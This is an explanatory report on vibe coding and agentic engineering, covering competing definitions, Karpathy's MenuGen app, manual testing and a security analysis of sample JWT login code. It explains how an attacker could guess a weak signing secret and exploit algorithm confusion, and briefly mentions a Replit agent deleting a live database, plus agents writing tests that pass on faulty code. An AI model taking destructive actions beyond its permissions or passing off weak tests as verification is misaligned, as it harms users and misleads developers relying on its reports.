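# Vibe coding: programming with a language model prompt by prompt, and its limits

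## What vibe coding means

Vibe coding is a way of building software in which a person describes a change in ordinary language, a large language model writes the code, and the person runs the program to see whether it does what they wanted. If it doesn't, they describe what is wrong and the model tries again. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, named the practice in February 2025. Within a year the term was in dictionaries and people were using it for different things. Some use it for code that nobody reads, others for a back-and-forth in which a programmer checks each piece the model produces, and many for any programming with AI. The difference matters when weighing the evidence, because a professional who reads every line may catch errors that would remain in unread code.

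### Models, prompts and coding agents

A large language model is a program that continues text. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". Computer programs are also text, so a large enough model trained on enough of them can continue a program from its opening line. The text given to the model is called the prompt. Models process text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the companies that run the models charge by the token. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once.

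Models keep no memory from one prompt to the next. To continue a conversation, the chat software resends the whole exchange with each new prompt, including the model's earlier answers, and puts the new request at the end. The same prompt therefore costs more in a long session than in a short one, and takes up more of the context window.

On its own, a model can only return text. A coding agent is a model in a loop with tools that let it edit files, run commands and read the results. A surrounding program, the harness, lists the available tools in the prompt. When the model's output includes a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model can therefore write a program, run it, read the error message and change the program without human intervention. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two popular coding agents. In *What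 is agentic engineering?*, Willison treats the ability to run code as essential, because without it the model's output is of limited value.

The remaining terms come from ordinary programming. Suppose someone asks a model to halve the padding, or empty space, around a web page's sidebar. The change arrives as a diff, a list of the lines it adds and removes. This diff might remove a line that sets the padding to 20 pixels and add one that sets it to 10. Code review means reading the diff and judging it before accepting it. Manual testing means opening the page and looking. An automated test is a small stored program that makes a check by itself, such as loading the page and confirming that the menu button opens the menu, and a developer or an agent can rerun it after every change. A regression is a failure in something that worked before a change, such as the menu button no longer working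 after the padding is changed. Manual testing is prone to miss regressions, because a person who has just asked for a narrower sidebar will look at the sidebar and may not check the menu. Technical debt is later work caused by shortcuts in how the code was written. For example, if the model has copied the padding value into nine files, the next change to it needs nine edits.

### Karpathy's post

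The sidebar request is Karpathy's own example, from the 2 February 2025 post on X that introduced the term. *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (Willison, 2025) quotes the post in full. Karpathy was dictating requests to Composer, a feature of the code editor Cursor, using one of Anthropic's Sonnet models. He pressed "Accept All" on every change and had stopped reading the diffs. When he got an error message, he pasted it in with no comment, which usually fixed it. When the model couldn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew so much that he would have had to read it for a while to understand it. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" and reported that it mostly worked.

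Karpathy's description combines two practices. He ran the program himself, looked at the result, and gave any error messages back to the model. He also didn't read the code. The two practices went together naturally enough in February 2025 (Claude Code came out three weeks later), but neither requires the other. A person can test after every prompt and also read each diff, or can have an agent do the testing and read nothing. Much of the later disagreement about the term arises because some writers define it by the first practice and others by the second.

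Karpathy wrote the post as a very experienced programmer. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025) points out that a fix that only "usually" works is tolerable for someone who can repair the code when it doesn't. Beginners can't do that. In a reply that Willison reproduced in March 2025, Karpathy also wrote that he rarely went "full out vibe coding" and more often still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked.

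The term spread quickly. According to *Explaining vibe coding* (Rijo, 2026), Merriam-Webster added it to its list of slang and trending words on 8 March 2025, five weeks after the post that coined it, and Collins Dictionary named it Word of the Year on 6 November. Rijo adds that most people who adopted the term dropped the qualification about weekend projects.

### Competing definitions

By mid-March 2025, Willison was objecting to the wider use of the term. He defines vibe coding as building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. In his view, a developer who has reviewed and tested every line, and could explain it to someone else, is doing ordinary software development, even if the model wrote all of it. He worried that the loose use would dilute the term and give people a false idea of what responsible programming with AI can achieve. He still recommended vibe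 coding to beginners and experts when the stakes were low, and had published more than 80 small experiments built this way. He warned about passwords, private data, and outside services that charge by use, where an unnoticed bug can cost thousands of dollars.

Willison soon felt he was losing the argument. He described what was happening with a term from the software writer Martin Fowler, "semantic diffusion", which means that a word's definition weakens as the word spreads to people who never read the original. Fowler took the same side. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), he defines the practice as prompting, trying the result and prompting again "without looking at any of the code". He thinks forgetting that the code exists explains both the usefulness and the limits of the method. Someone who never looks at the code needs no programming skill, but also will not notice when the code is insecure or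 badly built. The research review *Vibe Coding* (2026) also adopts Willison's boundary.

Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *Vibe Coding vs. Agentic Coding*, kept the other half of Karpathy's post, the repeated prompting. In their account, the developer writes a prompt, the model returns code, and the developer "reviews, critiques, and refines the prompt or directly edits the code" before repeating the cycle. They describe the model as a conversational co-pilot and contrast this with "agentic coding", in which the developer states a goal and an agent plans the work, carries it out and tests it. They distinguish the two by who runs and tests the code, and they largely assume that the developer reads it.

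This reading of Karpathy is hard to defend, since the paper credits him with the term and he had just announced that he no longer read diffs. It is also not entirely consistent with the paper's own warning about technical debt from "rapid, less scrutinized code generation". But the paper points to a real distinction that Willison's definition leaves out. Someone who runs the program after each small instruction knows which instruction broke it, but they lose that information if they get back a finished feature after an hour, whether or not they go on to read the code.

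Some people use the term more broadly. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study based on interviews and social media posts, quotes one practitioner for whom vibe coding is simply generating code from natural language and another for whom the point is not caring what the code looks like. Academic definitions vary similarly, as two quoted in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) show. Meske and colleagues define vibe coding as a "collaborative flow" between humans and generative AI, conducted in natural language, and leave open whether anyone reads the output. Fawzy and colleagues describe people working by intuition and trial and error, without necessarily understanding the code or testing it rigorously. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, covers the range of uses with a spectrum that runs from minimal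 review, or "pure" vibe coding, to structured validation with tests and human reviewers.

The spectrum, from no review of the code to full review, probably reflects how people use the term. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* is also right that the developers who use the term, not researchers, will settle its meaning. But such a broad term is not much use for judging evidence. In March 2025 Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups, reported that about a quarter of its newest companies had code that was roughly 95 percent AI-generated. Rijo points out that the question covered AI-generated code in general. The founders may have read all of that code or none of it, so the figure doesn't show how far vibe coding had spread among startups.

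### Agentic engineering

By early 2026, professionals wanted a separate name for their work. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, complained that "vibe coding" had come to cover everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined process in which humans oversee agents. Willison had suggested "vibe engineering", but Osmani thought the name would alarm any executive if it were used for work on the company's payment system. Fowler prefers "agentic programming".

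The name that caught on, "agentic engineering", was also Karpathy's. On 4 February 2026 he posted a retrospective, which gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces in full. He called his original post a throwaway and recalled that people had then used vibe coding mostly for fun projects and demos because the models were weak. A year later, he wrote, working through agents was becoming the default for professionals, with "more oversight and scrutiny", and the aim was to gain speed without losing any quality. "Agentic engineering" was his favourite name for this, "agentic" because developers now directed agents and wrote almost no code themselves, and "engineering" because doing it well takes expertise that a person can learn. Later that month, Gutowska's *What is agentic engineering?* (2026) explained the term on IBM's website and credited Karpathy with it.

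The timing had a lot to do with better models. Willison (2026) writes in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that two models released in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, took coding agents from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. In a post that Willison quoted in February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

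It is less clear how much code an engineer has to read for the new term to apply. Osmani expects the engineer to write a specification first, review every diff and keep out any module they can't explain. Karpathy asked for oversight but didn't specify what form it should take, and during 2026 some experienced developers, including Willison, began leaving some of their agents' code unread.

### The terms from here on

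Because the term has many meanings, this report uses *vibe coding* to mean building software by prompting a language model and judging the result mainly by running it. In *strict vibe coding*, nobody reads the generated code, which is what Willison and Fowler mean by "vibe coding". In *co-piloting*, the person gives one small instruction at a time, then runs and tests the result before giving the next. Sapkota and colleagues call this vibe coding, but co-piloting as defined here leaves open whether the person also reads the code. In *delegation*, the person states a goal, and a coding agent plans, writes, runs and tests the code before reporting back. *Agentic engineering* is the professional use of coding agents by people who remain accountable for the software.

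| | Nobody reads the code | Someone reads the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Co-piloting: the person runs and tests after each instruction** | Karpathy's weekend projects | "Vibe coding" as Sapkota and colleagues describe it |
| **Delegation: the agent runs and tests until it reports back** | An agent whose changes the user accepts automatically | Agentic engineering as Osmani describes it |

Both boxes in the left-hand column are strict vibe coding. The lower one was hardly practical when Karpathy wrote his first post. By the summer of 2026 it was common enough that Rijo described the ordinary vibe coding loop as one where the tool, rather than the person, builds and runs the program.

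Coding models at the end of 2026 can do far more than the one Karpathy was dictating to. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game "a LOT more fun". The model spent 12 hours playtesting new features and rebalancing the game, and Willison found the result deeply entertaining. He writes that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, can build any software that a person can imagine and clearly describe.

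## MenuGen, an app built by prompting and tested by hand

Karpathy's first post described vibe coding as a method for throwaway weekend projects, but two months later he had turned one such project into a product. MenuGen takes a photograph of a restaurant menu and shows a generated picture of each dish, for diners who don't recognize the names. He got the first version working around a hackathon, then kept going until strangers could sign up and pay. Karpathy reports in *Vibe coding MenuGen* (April 2025) that Cursor and Claude 3.7 wrote all of the code and that he doesn't really know how the app works. He is an expert programmer but had almost no experience of web development.

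### Prompt, run, look, prompt again

This was co-piloting, with Karpathy running each result on his own computer and giving the model the error, or some documentation, when something failed. For example, when he was adding payments, he pasted in the first snippet of starter code from Stripe, the payments company, and Cursor marked it as full of errors. He told Claude to "fix errors" and repeated this a few times until they were gone. He realised only later that Stripe had given him JavaScript, while his app was in TypeScript, a stricter variant of the same language. Claude could fix the errors without him knowing this because the error messages contained enough information.

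The loop works best when each turn takes seconds and any failure shows up on the screen. The visible part of a web page meets both conditions, and the model very quickly produced a good-looking one with animations and a layout that adapted to screen size, though it had no backend yet. Karpathy felt that he was 80 percent done, but later put the figure closer to 20.

### Outside the code editor

Most of the remaining work took place in browser tabs. MenuGen needed OpenAI's models to read the menu, Replicate to generate the pictures, Vercel to host the app, Clerk and Google to sign users in, and Stripe to charge them. Each service had its own account, settings and documentation, and most issued API keys. An API is the interface through which one program calls another, and an API key is a secret string that identifies the customer making the call.

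The first problem was Claude's outdated knowledge. A model learns from text collected before a cutoff date, so if a company changes its API afterwards, the model will still write code for the old version. Claude kept using OpenAI model names and input formats that had since changed. For Clerk, it wrote about 1,000 lines that seemed to rely on a discontinued API. Karpathy solved both problems by copying the current documentation into the prompt. That wasn't enough for Replicate, because its official documentation was also out of date. The service now returned a kind of object that neither he nor Claude understood.

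Google later measured how much this matters. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (March 2026) describes a test in which Google's models wrote code for its Gemini API, and an answer failed if it used an old Google software library. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28.2 percent of the time, and Google reports that this rose to 96.6 percent once the agent had a "skill", a set of instructions with access to live documentation. Code that calls an old library may still run, so the low scores probably overstate how often a user would have seen a failure. But the jump shows that the model could already write the code and mostly lacked current facts. According to Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a summary of a conference talk, the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash passes more than 70 percent of the time without the skill, though it still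 needs the skill to reach 90.

Pasting in documentation doesn't help when the fault is in a setting on someone else's website. Karpathy kept his API keys in a file on his own computer, and his project was correctly configured to leave that file out of the code he uploaded, since anyone with the keys can spend the owner's money. Vercel built the app from the uploaded code, so the app had no keys and the site didn't work. He asked Claude and ChatGPT, read documentation and searched the web. After an hour he realised that he had to enter the keys by hand on a settings page at Vercel. The code Claude had written was fine, but Claude had no access to that page.

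Setting up sign-in was worse. Clerk's production mode required a domain that the developer owned, so Karpathy bought menugen.app, connected it to Vercel and changed the domain's DNS records, which direct browsers to the right server. To let people sign in with Google, he created a project and a credential in Google's cloud console, waited for an approval, and went back and forth between all three companies' settings. He thought about giving up but felt better the next morning.

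The live system also behaved differently from the copy on Karpathy's computer. Vercel's build failed over minor problems, such as unused variables, that had caused no trouble locally. Because the errors appeared only on Vercel, he had to upload fake changes to trigger another build. OpenAI limited his new account to a few requests every ten minutes. Vercel also published his private, unfinished project at a public, easily guessed address, which local testing had not revealed.

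Karpathy never added a database. Without one, MenuGen loses its results when the user refreshes the page, and requests for long menus can time out. He knew the proper solution, but it meant signing up for at least two more services, and he left it for later.

Beginners met this kind of obstacle before they had written a prompt. In *Vibe coding before the trend*, Van Bokhorst and Suilen (2026) describe giving Cursor to four groups of students in early 2025. Three of the groups were mostly from outside computing. The students were good at saying what they wanted, although the two lecturers had expected prompting to be the hard part. But some couldn't find where Cursor had installed itself, opened projects in the wrong folder, or got stuck installing the packages their programs needed. The report is based on 107 written reflections and the lecturers' observations, so we can't tell from it how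 common each problem was. The lecturers think the setup barriers would have been much lower a year later.

### What agents could do a year later

In a late March 2026 post on X, quoted by gu-log (2026), Karpathy wrote that the hardest part of building MenuGen "wasn't the code itself" but assembling the services. He wanted to tell an agent to "build menugen" and have it do everything, including getting the keys and putting the app online. That would require a command an agent can run for every step that a person performs by clicking on a website. He called this "just barely technically possible and expected to work maybe".

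Stripe was already working on making this setup easier. Latent Space's *Everything is CLI* (2026) reports that Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, cited MenuGen as a direct inspiration for Stripe Projects, which the company previewed that month. Stripe Projects lets a developer or an agent open an account with another company, get an API key and set up billing with one typed command. When Stripe (2026) opened the service to everyone that spring, it covered 32 providers, including Vercel, Clerk and Supabase, one of the databases that Karpathy had put off adding.

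Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and sells domain names, joined on 30 April. An agent can now create a Cloudflare account, buy a domain and put an app online there. The user still has to accept the terms of service, add a payment method if there isn't one, and approve access to any existing account. By default, Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with each provider.

That handles much, but not all, of the work that sent Karpathy from tab to tab. In Stripe's *From init to deploy*, Anna Spysz, who works in developer relations there, describes using Stripe Projects to build a tool that corrects video subtitles. One command linked the service that supplied the language models and put its key into the settings file on her computer. She added a credit card through a web dashboard. Before going live, she also had to copy the key into Vercel's production settings, a step on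 which Karpathy had lost an hour. She did this with one command, which an agent with terminal access could also have run.

In a later post, *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Rami Banna, who leads the product, writes that agents can now write code and connect it to APIs independently. But many of the surrounding steps, such as setting up accounts and managing credentials, are "still too hard for agents to do on their own". Stripe has a commercial reason to stress the problem, since it sells a solution. Still, Karpathy found the same gap between coding and setup in 2025, and it has since widened.

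At an event in April 2026, Karpathy went further and said that MenuGen shouldn't exist. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, his write-up with a transcript that a model cleaned up, describes how he had seen someone give Google's Gemini a photograph of a menu and ask it to overlay pictures of the dishes. Gemini returned the same photograph with the pictures added. One prompt had replaced the whole app, with no need for hosting or a sign-in page. He had half expected this in 2025, when he wondered whether MenuGen could be "just a prompt". He still hoped to see an agent pass the "build MenuGen" test, as a measure of how well online services suited agents.

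### Why checking by hand scales badly

MenuGen's users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, and Claude's code matched each payment to a user by comparing email addresses. A customer who signed in with one address and paid with another would not have received the credits. This error had nothing to do with missing information. Karpathy noticed it and told Claude, which corrected the code by attaching a unique user ID to each payment. A year later, he was still using the error as an example of the mistakes that agents make.

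Running the app would probably not have revealed the bug, because a developer testing a new payment page is likely to use the same email address throughout, in which case everything works. Karpathy caught it because he was watching what the model did more closely than in February, when he described accepting every change unread.

Manual testing has a further problem, which grows with the app. Suppose someone adds 20 features one at a time, and any addition might cause a regression. To be safe, they check everything after each addition. That means one check after the first feature, two after the second, and so on up to 20:

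1 + 2 + 3 + ... + 20 = (20 × 21) / 2 = 210

At two minutes per check, retesting every feature after each addition takes seven hours. Checking only the newest feature each time takes 20 checks, or 40 minutes, but misses every regression. With full retesting, the number of checks grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

| Features | Checks, newest feature only | Checks, everything after each addition |
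|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 |
| 40 | 40 | 820 |

Even 210 is too low, because it counts each feature on its own. The email bug involved two features, sign-in and payment, that could each work correctly alone, and twenty features form 190 pairs.

Hardly anyone will do all this by hand. People check the new feature and whatever else they happen to notice, so they might not find a bug from the sixth feature until they've added the fifteenth, when they can no longer tell which step caused it.

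A version-control system such as Git helps with this by saving all the project's files whenever the developer makes a commit, so that any saved version can be restored later. A developer who commits after each working change has a checkpoint to return to if the next prompt goes wrong. Checkpoints also help find the source of an old regression. If sign-in worked after the first of 20 commits and fails after the last, the developer can try the tenth. If sign-in works there, the fault came later; otherwise, it came with the tenth commit or earlier. By halving the range each time, the developer needs at most five checks to find the commit that introduced the fault.

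Somebody still has to notice the regression, though, because checkpoints don't detect it. Checkpoints also restore only files, so going back to yesterday's version of MenuGen's code wouldn't undo a change to the DNS records or to a setting at Vercel.

Saved automated tests reduce how much a person has to check by hand. The person tries each new feature once and has the model write a test for it, and the computer runs all the saved tests after each addition. After the twentieth feature there are 20 tests, and the computer has done the 210 checks. A coding agent can also run the tests before it reports back. Spysz had Claude write an extended test suite and review her changes before she put the subtitle tool online.

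A test that signs in and pays with the same email address would have passed on Claude's faulty payment code. A model that writes both the code and the test may well assume in both that the two addresses match.

### Loops of failed fixes

Karpathy could usually tell when he had to look elsewhere for the cause of a problem. *An experiment in vibe coding*, by the experienced web developer Nolan Lawson, describes how his wife, who is not a developer, got stuck. Over the holidays in December 2025, Lawson wanted to give her an app for her travel plans, and he first had her try to make it herself with Bolt, a service that builds web apps from prompts. She knew some HTML and CSS and had used WordPress. The model made a mistake and repeatedly failed to fix it, and nothing she tried helped.

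"It still doesn't work" gives the model almost no new information. The next attempt starts from the same code and lacks the same information, with a longer record of failures in the conversation. Models can also lose earlier instructions in long conversations. Each failed fix may leave some of its changes behind, so after five attempts the program can contain the original bug and leftover code from five failed fixes. Going back to a checkpoint removes the leftover code, but the next prompt still needs to include information that the earlier ones didn't.

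Lawson moved the project to Claude Code and kept to his rule of not editing the code himself. When something failed, he could tell the model that the problem was on the server, ask it to write a test for a particular component, or give it a screenshot to show why the layout was wrong. When typing and clicking felt slow, he copied measurements from the browser's performance tools into the prompt until the agent found that the page was redrawing itself too often. To use the hosting company's dashboard, he posted screenshots and asked Claude where to click. The app took him about five hours of hands-on work on a $20 subscription, and his wife was happy with it.

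Lawson concluded that the tools were "decidedly not ready for non-programmers yet". A reader commented on the post that he had built three apps, with databases and sign-in, without touching any code, and that he used a second model to check the changes. Lawson's comparison with his wife is also imperfect because she was using Bolt and he was mostly using Claude Code, which he considered much better at fixing things. Some of his success may have been due to the tool, but he also had many problems with Claude Code and got through them because he knew what to show it.

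Once the app was finished, further changes were easy. Lawson attributes this to the small codebase and extensive tests, which let Claude fix minor bugs without much trouble. He still does not intend to work this way at his job, where colleagues need to understand the code and customers pay for it.

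## One login feature built by prompting and by delegation

Karpathy and Lawson built different apps with different tools, so their experiences don't show how much the way of working mattered. Sapkota and colleagues sketch a fairer comparison, which keeps the feature the same, a login system, and changes only the method, from co-piloting to delegation. The sample code they print for the co-piloted version has two security faults, and ordinary use of the program would reveal neither.

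### How a login token works

A server that uses tokens checks the user's password once and then gives the browser a token, which the browser sends with every later request. The example uses the JSON Web Token (JWT) format, which has three parts: a header that names the signing algorithm, a payload with facts such as the user's name and an expiry time, and a signature. Anyone who holds the token can read the payload, but the signature is meant to stop them from changing it.

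The sample code uses python-jose, a Python library for these tokens. The library signs with an algorithm called HS256 by default, as Debian's *jws.py*, a copy of one of its source files, shows. The server computes the signature from the other two parts and a secret:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, header + "." + payload)

When a token comes back, the server recomputes the signature and compares it with the one in the token. If Bob has changed the name in his payload to Alice, the signatures differ and the server refuses the token. Bob can't compute the right signature because he doesn't know the secret. If he did, he could make a valid token for Alice or anyone else, since HS256 uses the same secret to sign tokens and to check them.

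### Who does what

Suppose an app has account pages but no login. Someone who is co-piloting might first ask the model for a page that takes an email address and a password and returns a token. They start the server and try it. Next they ask for a function that checks tokens, and then ask the model to use it on the account pages. For testing, Sapkota and colleagues suggest curl or Postman, two programs that send requests to a server and show the replies. If a request that should work gets a 403 ("forbidden") reply, the person tells the model and asks for a fix.

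With delegation, the person writes something like "add token login and protect the account pages". In the paper's outline, the agent looks through the addresses the server responds to, writes a check that runs before each request, adds it to the app, and tests it with simulated requests. If a test fails, the agent changes the code and tries again.

| Step | Co-piloting | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
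| Splitting the task | The person chooses each small request | The agent makes a plan from the goal |
| Writing the code | A model | A model |
| Running it | The person starts the server | The agent runs the app in an isolated environment |
| Testing it | The person sends requests and looks at the replies | The agent writes and runs automated tests |
| Remembering earlier decisions | The person, plus the chat while the session lasts | The agent, by rereading project files and its own notes |
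| Repairing faults | The person reports the error and the model writes a fix | The agent reads the error and tries again, and the person deals with what it can't fix |

A model writes the code in both columns, and it could be the same model. What delegation changes is everything around the writing.

The sample code for the co-piloted version defines a function that checks tokens but doesn't attach it to any page. The person has to attach it to every private page, and any page they forget stays open to the public. An agent that starts by listing all the page addresses is less likely to miss one.

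Sapkota and colleagues also give the agent's procedure as a short algorithm. In plainer words, it goes like this:

```
split the goal into subtasks
for each subtask:
    write the code
    run a test
    while the test fails:
        debug the code
        run the test again
combine the subtasks and return the result
```

The paper calls the output a "verified implementation", but the loop stops as soon as the tests pass, so "verified" means only that the code passed those tests. This version also tests each subtask separately but never the combination, so it could miss a bug like MenuGen's mismatched email addresses. Another of the paper's examples has a better design, running the full set of tests before the agent finishes.

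### A secret that anyone can guess

Two lines of the sample code contain the faults:

```
SECRET_KEY = "mysecret"
payload = jwt.decode(token, SECRET_KEY)
```

The top line writes the signing secret into the program, where everyone with access to the code can read it. Sapkota and colleagues list secrets in code among the common risks of vibe coding shortly before this sample, but they go straight from the sample to how the developer should test it. The model may well have learned this from documentation, since the examples in python-jose's source files use the key "secret", which is dangerous only if an app copies it.

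A person testing this login would probably log in, send the token to an account page, and see the page open. They might then change a few characters in the token and send it again, and the server would reply with 403. Both results are correct, and both would be the same with a long random secret. The tests show that the server checks signatures, but not how hard it is for a stranger to forge a valid one.

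An attacker can easily guess this app's signing secret. They sign up for an ordinary account and receive a valid token. They then compute the signature for that token with "password", "secret", "mysecret" and so on, until the result matches the real one. They do this on their own computer, so the server's owner sees no failed logins. Once they have the secret, they write a payload with another user's name, sign it, and send it to the server, which treats them as that user. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020) warns about this kind of attack and forbids using memorable passwords as HS256 keys.

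There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, strings of eight lowercase letters. At an assumed billion guesses per second, an attacker could try them all in three and a half minutes. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which would take more than 10⁶⁰ years to try at the same speed.

In practice, attackers can start with a much shorter list. Invicti, which sells security scanners for websites, analysed about 20,000 web apps that language models had generated. *Security issues in vibe coded web apps analyzed* reports that 1,182 of them, or about 6 percent, contained the string "supersecretkey", and that several different models had produced it. Some of these apps may have used the string for something other than logins, so the figure doesn't show how many logins an attacker could forge, but the string is still a good first guess.

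Extra login features don't stop an attacker who can make their own token. In one of the paper's sample conversations, the developer asks for password hashing and two-factor authentication, in which the user enters a one-time code as well as a password. The server would check the password and the code before issuing a token, but an attacker who makes their own token skips those checks.

The fix is small. The program should read a long random secret from the server's settings, as MenuGen did with its API keys. If the old secret was ever in a Git repository, it is still in the earlier commits, so the owner has to replace it as well as move it. Replacing the secret logs every user out once.

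### The missing list of algorithms

The other fault is harder to see because it's an omission. A token's header specifies its signing algorithm, and the sender controls the header, so the server's code should give the library a list of the algorithms it accepts. In python-jose this list is optional. The default is no list, according to NetApp's copy of the function's documentation. The source file in Debian compares the token's algorithm with the list only if there is one. The sample code in the paper doesn't pass a list, although the documentation's examples do.

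With a text secret, the omission does little harm by itself, because an attacker who switches to a related algorithm still needs the secret. It becomes dangerous if someone later changes the app to public-key signing, where the server signs tokens with a private key and checks them with a public key that it can safely give to anyone. An attacker can then forge a token, change its header to HS256, and sign it using the public key as the secret. If the server uses the algorithm named in the header, it computes the same signature from the same key and accepts the token.

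python-jose tries to prevent this by refusing to use anything that looks like a public key as an HS256 secret. A 2024 bug report, python-jose's *Algorithm confusion with OpenSSH ECDSA keys and other key formats*, pointed out that some kinds of key got past the check and proposed that the library insist on a list. The security company Rapid7 describes the later fix as incomplete. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-85394*, another key format still gets through in versions up to 3.5.0 when the app doesn't restrict the algorithms. So a prompt like "switch to public-key signing" could turn a harmless omission from months earlier into a way into every account. The valid token would still work and the corrupted one would still fail.

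PyJWT, another Python library, handles this better. Its *Changelog* records that it has required an explicit list of algorithms by default since version 2.0.0. Without one, the call fails even for a valid token, so the developer finds the omission the first time they try to log in. Since version 2.11.0, the library also warns about short keys such as "mysecret", which has 8 bytes when the recommended minimum for HS256 is 32. For these two faults, the choice of library probably matters more than the choice between co-piloting and delegation.

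Developers can easily bypass even PyJWT's check by filling in the list from the token's own header, which restores the original problem. PyJWT's documentation page *Digital Signature Algorithms* warns against doing this. A model prompted with only the error message could return this sort of fix.

### What the agent's tests would catch

Sapkota and colleagues list their agent's steps but print none of its code. There is no reason to think the agent would have chosen a better secret. It could write the same two lines, then write one test that logs in and expects the account page to open, and another that alters the token and expects a 403. The person made the same checks by hand, and the faulty code passes both. The agent might instead create its test token by signing a payload directly with the app's secret. An attacker forges a token the same way, but the agent's results would show this as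 a passed test.

The loop is much better at catching faults that cause a visible failure. The paper includes one, probably by accident. A developer asks why a request gives a 403, and the model replies that the token lacks an audience field, which names the service the token is for, and recommends adding it. python-jose accepts a token without an audience, but rejects a token that has one unless the server's code says which audience to expect. The sample code doesn't, so following the advice there would lock out every user. An agent would run its tests, see that valid tokens no longer worked, and try something else. A person co-piloting would also find out, but only after logging in again.

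A test has to check for the weak secret to catch it. For example, a test could take a token from the app and try to reproduce its signature with a few thousand common secrets, failing if any of them works. A scanner that searches source code for passwords would also work. Sapkota and colleagues describe agentic systems as having scanners built in, whereas a vibe coder has to run them separately. But their agent's steps for the login don't include a scan, and anyone can run a scanner on code from a chat window.

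The other safety features that they credit to agents mostly address a different danger. They list isolation from the rest of the computer, limits on memory and processing power, a log of the agent's actions, and an automatic return to an earlier version when tests fail. Isolation and limits protect the developer's machine from the agent. The weak secret threatens the app's users, and because it doesn't cause any test to fail, it doesn't trigger the return to an earlier version.

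Some evidence suggests that agents do leave secrets in code. A 2026 report by GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, found that code changes made with Claude Code's help exposed secrets more than twice as often as changes by humans alone, according to IBM. The agent may not be responsible for the whole difference, because people who use Claude Code may have different experience or work on different kinds of projects. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that delegation solves this problem.

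### Two questions that the comparison combines

Most of the dozen or so points on which Sapkota and colleagues compare "vibe coding" with "agentic coding" depend on whether the person gives small instructions or a whole goal. For "mysecret", it matters more whether anyone reads the code, as the four combinations show:

| Instructions | Is the code read? | A tool or practice | Who could notice "mysecret" |
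|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | No | Cursor, with "Accept All" on every change | Nobody, unless a test or scan looks for it |
| One step at a time | Yes | GitHub Copilot, with the person reading each answer | The person, in a few lines of new code |
| A whole goal | No | Claude Code, with automatic acceptance of its changes | Nobody, unless a test or scan looks for it |
| A whole goal | Yes | Google's Jules, with a person reviewing the finished change | The reviewer, somewhere in a much larger diff |

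The paper's account of Jules is a good example of delegating code while still being able to read it. A developer gave the agent one instruction, which was to connect Google's Gemini model to the software for a robot. Jules copied the project, read its introductory file, and picked out the two files that needed changes. It added the code that sends requests and handles replies, updated the project's instructions, and saved everything as a separate version so the developer could read every line before accepting it.

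In other examples, it's less clear what the human reviews. When an agent updates a project's outside libraries, the developer "reviews logs and approves" the change. A log for the login feature would accurately record that the agent had added token checks and that all tests had passed, but the developer could read the whole log without learning what the secret was.

Reading the code doesn't guarantee that someone will catch its flaws either. Almost any programmer would notice "mysecret", but to notice the missing list of algorithms, they would have to know that the library accepts one and why it matters. The code appeared in a paper about the strengths and weaknesses of these methods, so some people with relevant expertise have presumably read it. The paper may have simplified the sample to keep it short, though, as documentation often does.

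Delegation also makes the code harder to review. A co-pilot user gets a dozen-line function and can ask about each line. An agent might return the same function along with the login page, tests, new settings and changes to ten other files. The secret is just as visible in the larger change, but the reviewer is more likely to skim.

### How the comparison has aged

The paper is a conceptual review and contains no measurements. Each of its 20 use cases consists of a prompt and a description of what the AI does with it, and the paper reports no success rates from running them. One case covers user registration and says the result typically includes "secure password storage", but the paper reports no test of this. Another says agents reduce the time it takes to repair faults, again without figures. The descriptions are useful for understanding how the tools are meant to work, but they aren't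 evidence that one method produces safer or better software.

The paper's placement of products is also questionable. Its main table lists Replit Agent, alongside GitHub Copilot and Cursor, as an example of vibe coding, although the same table defines vibe coding by the person's control over running and testing. A mid-2025 study by Chen and others classed Replit as an agent, and a Replit agent later deleted a live database it had access to. Product names are a poor guide because people can use most of these tools in either way. For example, Lawson gave Claude Code, which the paper classes as agentic, one small correction after another.

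The table lists agentic coding as "emerging and experimental", which was a fair description in the first half of 2025 but was outdated within a year. By February 2026, Karpathy was describing work through agents as the default for professionals.

Sapkota and colleagues argue that the two modes are converging. Chat-based tools such as Replit's Ghostwriter had begun to run and debug code, while Codex, Claude Code and Jules accepted goals in ordinary conversation and asked questions when something was unclear. Their example of the combined approach is another login feature. The user asks for a secure login system with two-factor authentication and a record of who did what, and the AI divides up the work, builds and tests each part, and presents the results for review. The example closely anticipated Rijo's description of ordinary vibe coding in 2026.

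They recommend using vibe coding for early drafts and agents to turn the drafts into finished products. That makes sense for speed, but if the draft contains "mysecret" and the login works, an agent told to prepare the app for release has no failing test to lead it to the secret. Somebody has to read the draft at the handover or ask for a security check.

### An assistant against an agent

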